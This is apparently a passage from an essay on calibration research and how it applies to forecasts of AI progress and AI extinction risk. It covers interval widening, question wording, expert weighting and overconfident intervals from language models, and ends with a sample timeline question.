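Doubling is only an illustration. The narrowest intervals in Soll and Klayman's experiments were 40% as wide as they should have been. Widening the interval in this example by the corresponding factor of 2.5 would give a range of about 7 months to 33 years and a 30% chance of arrival within two years.

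### One event and no range

A risk estimate is a single probability that AI causes a stated harm, such as a 5% chance of human extinction, so it has no interval to widen. The harm will either happen or not, so the outcome can't fall outside a range as an egg count of 130 billion falls outside an estimate of 5 to 120 billion. A range of probabilities, such as 2 to 10%, can't be tested this way either, because the outcome will be extinction or survival, and neither is a percentage.

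The 1977 experiment on odds is closer to AI forecasts because its questions had two possible answers. It is good evidence that people who feel almost certain are wrong more often than they expect. But a person who knew nothing about two causes of death should have given each a 50% chance of being the more common, so it was clear that an overconfident answer should move toward 50%.

Extinction from AI has no such neutral point. If the neutral point were 50%, estimates of 1% and 99% should both move towards the middle. But the same starting point could be used for asteroids, engineered viruses and any other danger, and giving seven independent dangers a 50% chance each implies a 99% chance that at least one will strike. If the neutral point is how often humanity has gone extinct before, it is zero, and even an estimate of 1% might need to come down. Yudkowsky would reject that starting point,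 since he thinks people underestimate extinction partly because they have never seen it happen. Estimates could also move towards the average view of informed people, but this helps only if that average is well founded.

Calibration research can't establish which of these starting points to use. It gives reason to distrust judgment-based probabilities very close to 0 or 100%, but it doesn't provide a better number.

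### Confident dismissal and confident doom

That distrust applies first to people who are sure that AI is safe. In his chapter, Yudkowsky warns about reassurances that a danger is not worth worrying about because of A, B, C, D and E, all of which must be true. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. People tend to overestimate the chance that several things are all true, so a detailed reassurance can be more convincing than it should be.

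The finding also counts against Yudkowsky, who by 2022 was publicly saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues that people should give this view no more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. He bases his case on Yudkowsky's record rather than on the experiments. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI more capable than humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described a small team making the decisive advance in a basement with little computing power, but progress since then has taken enormous amounts of computing power.

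Garfinkel says he picked bad predictions and that a full survey would look better, so his list can't show how often Yudkowsky was wrong. It does show that Yudkowsky has been confident and mistaken about this kind of question before, which is more direct evidence about him than Harvard students' answers are. Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly.

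One commenter on the post agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought Garfinkel had drawn the wrong lesson. In the commenter's view, original thinkers make bold claims and some of those claims fail, so a mixed record is an unavoidable part of original thinking. The commenter preferred to correct Yudkowsky's probabilities for overconfidence and then give the corrected view considerable weight.

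Correcting an estimate for overconfidence only works if someone knows how large the correction should be. Another commenter took Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone to be about 99.99%. If so, work to prevent extinction from engineered diseases loses almost all its value, because it matters only in the one case in 10,000 where AI doesn't kill everyone first. Lowering the estimate to 95% makes that one case in 20, and lowering it to 50% makes it one in two. AI is an emergency at all three estimates, but other work is worth 5,000 times as much at 50% as at 99.99%.

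Defenders of a very high estimate can reply that it isn't a narrow prediction. The 2006 chapter calls extinction a disjunctive event, meaning it could happen in any of several ways, and argues that people underestimate the probability of such events. If disaster could happen in seven independent ways, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening is 52%. If each has a 50% chance, it rises to over 99%. On this view, predicting survival is the overconfident position, because survival requires avoiding all of these disasters.

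The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the routes being independent. If all seven require AI systems to have goals that their makers did not intend, better training methods could close them all together. In the extreme case, where the seven routes always succeed or fail together, a 10% chance for each gives an overall chance of 10%, not 52%. A sceptic can also describe the disaster as a chain, in which someone builds a dangerous system, the tests fail to detect the danger, and nobody stops it. Each description suggests a different answer, so the dispute has to be about how likely the steps are and how they are connected.

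### How AI forecasts have turned out

Recent AI forecasts provide a more direct test than quiz questions, but only if we distinguish two kinds of error. Forecasts can be off in one direction, as when everyone expects progress to be slower than it is, and then they need to be shifted. Their ranges can also be too narrow and need widening. A single best guess can reveal only the error in direction, because it gives no range to check.

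Most of the published record on AI forecasts concerns the direction of their errors. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

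Other results are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people's predictions of where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Most of these people expected advanced AI soon.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (RE-Bench; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
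| Cybersecurity challenges (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Some well-known forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI research speeding up until it produced superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July 2026. Forecasters can also be too optimistic about other technologies. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide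 from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The interval experiments could not have predicted the direction of any of these errors.

There is much less evidence on confidence. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters in the tournament had given this only a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%. Across that result and three test scores, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

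Those numbers are low, but the four surprises about AI progress are not independent. A forecaster who underestimated the general pace would probably do badly on all four questions. And if a question divides possible scores into many brackets, even a well-calibrated forecaster will give a modest probability to the bracket that turns out to be right. The results are therefore strong evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but weaker evidence that they were overconfident.

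Disagreement between forecasters doesn't show how wide each forecaster's own range would be. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard set of programming problems. According to Todd, the score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most of the group had clearly guessed low, but any one of them might have given a range wide enough to include 53%.

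Todd did publish results for his own ranges, counting three of five formal forecasts as inside his interval and two as much too slow. He doesn't state the confidence level, and two of the three hits were forecasts for the end of 2026 that he scored in October because they seemed to be on course. If the errors were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer hits about a quarter of the time with 80% intervals and about 8% of the time with 90% intervals. Five forecasts are too few to show overprecision, especially since faster progress than expected could have caused both misses.

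His explanation for the slow forecasts suggests how a range can end up too narrow. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether it would continue at the new rate or return to the old one, so he often predicted something halfway between. That is a reasonable best guess, but a range around it has to be wide enough to include both trends.

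## How to ask for AI forecasts

The wording of a question can matter more than the knowledge of the person answering it. In 1975, Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards asked five groups of students about the same 20 quantities, each group in a different way. Two groups named fractiles, as Alpert and Raiffa's students had. The other three received five fixed values for each quantity and judged how likely the true value was to exceed each one, such as the chance that Canada had more than 25 million people in 1973. Lichtenstein and colleagues report the results.

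| What people gave | Surprises (2% if calibrated) | Truth in interquartile range (50% if calibrated) |
|---|---|---|
| Fractiles | 34% | 42% |
| Fractiles, worded as odds | 24% | 53% |
| Probabilities for fixed values | 5% | 57% |
| Odds for fixed values | 5% | 47% |
| Odds for fixed values, on a logarithmic scale | 20% | 31% |

Each group had only seven to nine people, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The fixed values may also have given hints, since a student asked about a population of 25 million can guess that Canada doesn't have 2 million people. Forecasters can't get this kind of help from AI questions, because whoever picks the years doesn't know the answer either. The choice of years could just as easily mislead them.

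Tversky and Kahneman attribute overconfident intervals to people starting from the first number they think of and adjusting too little. Someone naming fractiles starts from a best guess, so the bounds end up too close together. Someone estimating the probability that the answer is above a given value may start from 50%, which would leave their probabilities too close to 50%. But Pitz found overconfidence even when he supplied the value, so this can't fully explain it.

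Other comparisons of the two formats gave mixed results. Pitz's 44 students also did worse with fractiles, but among Murphy and Winkler's weather forecasters, the five who named fractiles were better calibrated than the four who gave probabilities for fixed ranges. The order of the questions may matter too. Selvidge found 8% surprises when people gave the middle three fractiles before the extremes, and 16% when they gave the extremes first.

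### Bins and four-step questions

Haran, Moore and Morewedge developed the fixed-value question into a method called SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates). The researcher divides all possible values into bins of equal width, adding an open-ended bin at each end if the quantity has no natural limits. The forecaster gives each bin a probability, and the total must be 100%. The researcher can then add up the probabilities of neighbouring bins to get an interval at almost any level of confidence. Forecasters have to consider every bin, even those they give zero.

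Haran's *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates* describes six experiments with SPIES. In the first, 103 Pittsburgh residents forecast the city's high temperature one month ahead, using SPIES, an ordinary 90% range, and separate upper and lower bounds. The SPIES intervals contained the actual temperature significantly more often than the intervals from either of the other formats. SPIES also did better than ordinary ranges when Haran changed the number of bins and the span the bins covered.

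Bins don't remove overprecision completely. Soll and colleagues' participants were overconfident about commuting times even when they used fixed categories. Bins can also distort a forecast if people give each one some probability just because it is there. A question with five bins for dates after 2050 may well produce later AI forecasts than a question with one.

In the four-step method, which Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested in 2010, the expert gives a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, then says how likely the range is to contain the truth. The researcher then converts every range to the same confidence level. According to *How To Survey Confidence*, the 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time. This is about 12 percentage points too low, with a margin of error from 3.5 to 20.3 points, but substantially better than in earlier studies.

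*Assessing the Risk of a Canine Rabies Incursion in Northern Australia* used this method to ask experts about boats arriving from Indonesia and the dogs on board, and rescaled their ranges in proportion to confidence. If an expert is 60% sure of a range, proportional scaling to 80% makes it 1.33 times as wide (80/60). But if the expert's belief follows a normal distribution, the range should be 1.52 times as wide, so proportional scaling would leave it too narrow even if the expert had judged their confidence perfectly.

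Asking people to think harder seems to help less than changing the format. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, participants gave 90% ranges under several conditions. Two of these had them break the quantity into parts or consider why their first estimate might be wrong. In every condition, the ranges contained the true value between 30% and 35% of the time on average.

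### Widening a range afterwards

Someone who receives a range can also correct it. Suppose a forecaster's errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero. A 98% interval should extend 2.33 standard deviations either side of the best guess. If such intervals contain the truth only 57.4% of the time, as in Yudkowsky's account of the Harvard experiment, they extend 0.80 standard deviations either side. To contain it 98% of the time, they would have to be about 2.9 times as wide (2.33/0.80).

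This figure depends heavily on the assumption that errors are normally distributed. If they follow a Cauchy distribution, which has a similar shape in the middle but makes huge errors far more common, the intervals would have to be about 25 times as wide. The choice of distribution matters much less for 50% intervals. If these contain the truth only a third of the time, they have to be about 1.6 times as wide under a normal distribution and 1.7 times as wide under a Cauchy. A corrected interquartile range is therefore much more trustworthy than a corrected 98% interval.

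Forecasters who may already have widened their ranges can't easily tell whether to widen them again. One rule of thumb is to go back to the naive range and widen it once. The forecaster makes a best guess and sets bounds that seem reasonable, without aiming at any particular probability. About a third of true values fell inside the Harvard students' interquartile ranges, so the forecaster assumes this range has a one-third chance of containing the true value. Making it 1.5 times as wide gives a rough 50% interval, and tripling the 50% interval gives a rough 95% interval.

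For example, someone might think that a certain AI system will probably arrive in 4 to 9 years. The middle of that range is 6 years on a logarithmic scale. The rule gives a 50% interval of about 3.3 to 11 years and a 95% interval of about 1 to 37 years. Nobody knows whether naive ranges for AI dates are right a third of the time, so the result is only a starting point.

Lichtenstein and colleagues raised several objections to correcting other people's forecasts. An expert who suspects that an analyst will widen their range may narrow it in advance, and the analyst may then widen it further. The correction also assumes that the practice questions are as hard as the real ones. Analysts can check this assumption when forecasting tomorrow's temperature, but not when forecasting the arrival of AI.

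A theoretical objection to correcting forecasts is that the corrected numbers may break the rules of probability. Suppose a forecaster gives 80%, 10% and 10% to three periods in which AI might arrive. If, in the past, events they gave 80% happened 65% of the time and events they gave 10% happened 15% of the time, the corrected figures add up to only 95%. Stretching the whole distribution avoids this problem for a single arrival date, but it can still make related forecasts contradict each other. For example, the corrected forecasts might give AI a higher chance of being able to do every job by 2030 than of being able to do programming by then.

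### Training forecasters and weighting them

Alpert and Raiffa's students improved after one lesson, but a skill learned on quiz questions may not carry over to AI forecasts. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and it carried over modestly to several related tasks but not at all to two others. A short course is therefore probably worth taking, but completing one doesn't show that someone's AI forecasts are calibrated.

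Roger Cooke, who developed a widely used method of combining expert opinions, tests experts instead of trying to train them. In *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke 2022), each expert gives the .05, .25, .50, .75 and .95 fractiles for about ten questions whose answers the analyst knows or will learn. The fractiles divide the possible values into six ranges, which should contain 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and 5% of the true answers. To compare these expected shares, *p*, with the observed shares, *s*, the analyst adds up *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the six ranges and multiplies the sum by twice the number of questions. A chi-square test then gives the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

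Suppose an expert answers ten questions, and one true answer falls in each of the expert's two outer regions and two fall in each of the four inner regions. That expert scores about 0.96. A second expert, with three true answers in each outer region and one in each inner region, scores about 0.01. Cooke sets each expert's weight by multiplying this score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are. Informativeness usually varies by less than a factor of three within a panel, so the first expert would have at least 30 times the weight of the second. Ten questions are enough to reveal only large differences like this one.

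The test treats the questions as independent, but questions about AI often aren't, because their answers depend on the same general pace of progress. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that an ideal reasoner who learns each outcome before making the next forecast should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, the reasoner should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent.

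Practice questions should cover different parts of AI, such as test scores, revenue, chip production and public opinion. Even then, weighting forecasters by their accuracy on these questions might not change the long-run forecast much, since short-run accuracy was only weakly related to long-run views in the 2022 tournament.

### What happens when AI researchers answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. It assigned different question wordings at random, so its results can show how much the wording matters. There are newer surveys, including one in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

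Half the researchers gave the number of years until AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching a milestone. The others gave the chance that AI would reach it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the researchers who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, in about 2040. Those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in about 2057. Asking about fixed periods also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

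The students' results concern the width of ranges, but here the wording moved the whole forecast, so those results don't show that fixed years are better. AI forecasters have mostly underestimated the speed of progress in recent years, so the format that gives later dates may well give the worse median. The best approach for now is to assign each forecaster one of the two wordings at random and publish both sets of answers.

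The definition of the milestone made an even larger difference. The combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* by 2047, but didn't give it the same chance of being able to do every *occupation* until 2116. AI that can do every task should also be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the gap, though people who answered about occupations had first considered several specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. No standard correction for narrow ranges would remove the gap.

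Researchers now ask expert panels for forecasts in several ways. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming this would happen, they then gave the years by which the chance of it would reach 25%, 50% and 75%. The median answers were 80% for the first question and 2039, 2050 and 2065 for the second.

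For someone who held all the median views, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be half of 80%, or 40%, not 50%, and it would not reach 50% until about 2057. The three dates also describe only the middle half of the distribution, so they show little about the chance of AGI in the next few years.

The Institute also asked the panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and initially reported the average answer for rapid progress as a 23% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected to presenting the answers as probabilities, because an expert might expect 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid" while thinking that rapid progress is very unlikely. The Institute later changed the wording of its report.

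### Language models as forecasters

Language models also give ranges that are too narrow when asked for forecasts. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) gave 11 models 1,000 questions about events between September 2025 and January 2026, and a tool for searching earlier news. The best model's 90% intervals contained the truth 79.1% of the time, and the worst model's 61.5%. If the errors were normally distributed, the best model's intervals would need to be about 1.3 times as wide to reach 90%. The models' intervals contained the truth much less often when the numbers were very large, and newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

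Models do worse on some other tasks. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate statistics on health, personality and jobs, and the models' 95% intervals contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time. Giving the models more time to reason didn't consistently help. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of estimating causes and effects from data, the newer GPT-6 Astra's 95% intervals contained the truth 46% of the time.

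Some models also repeat the Harvard students' most striking mistake. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, for intervals at three levels of confidence. The intervals contained the true answer 63% of the time at 90% confidence, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

As with people, it may help to give the model a range and ask how likely it is to contain the answer. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had models guess a person's age at death, then estimate the chance that the guess was right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Models designed to reason before answering were 53.5% confident on average and right 54.2% of the time. But the full set of models was badly overconfident about the 1-year range, with average confidence of 34.2% when only 9.6% of guesses were that close.

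Models are easier to correct than people because they can answer hundreds of practice questions without getting tired or suspecting that someone will adjust their answers. Hobor and colleagues corrected models' intervals with a method called conformal prediction. For each practice question, they divided the model's error by the width of its interval. They then found a value that about 95% of these ratios did not exceed and used it to rescale the model's other intervals. If that value is 2, each new interval extends two old widths on either side of the best guess. This brought most hit rates close to 95%, but it works only if the real questions resemble the practice questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave the same warning about human experts in 1976.

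### A sample timeline question

A good question about AI timelines might look like this:

1. Imagine that a company sells an AI system that can do almost all the work in every desk job better than a top professional, for at most five times the cost. Divide 100% among these times for its arrival: within 1 year, 1 to 2 years, 2 to 4, 4 to 8, 8 to 16, 16 to 32, 32 to 64, and later or never.
2. What is the best reason to think it will arrive sooner than you expect? What is the best reason to think it will arrive later? Change your probabilities if you wish.
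3. Have you widened your answer to allow for overconfidence? If so, what was it before?

Before this, forecasters would answer ten practice questions in the same format about recent AI results they had not seen. A random half of the forecasters would name dates for 10%, 50% and 90% chances instead of using bins. The researcher should keep the answers from before and after step 2, because Hession and McCarthy's students often narrowed their ranges when they checked them.

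The evidence for using bins and for considering each end separately comes from questions whose answers researchers could look up or would soon learn, such as populations and next month's temperature. The SPIES bins were also equal in width, whereas the bins here double in length to give the near future more detail. Researchers have tested the two wordings on AI timelines and found that the answers differ, but they don't yet know which are more accurate. The third step is an untested precaution against correcting the same forecast twice.
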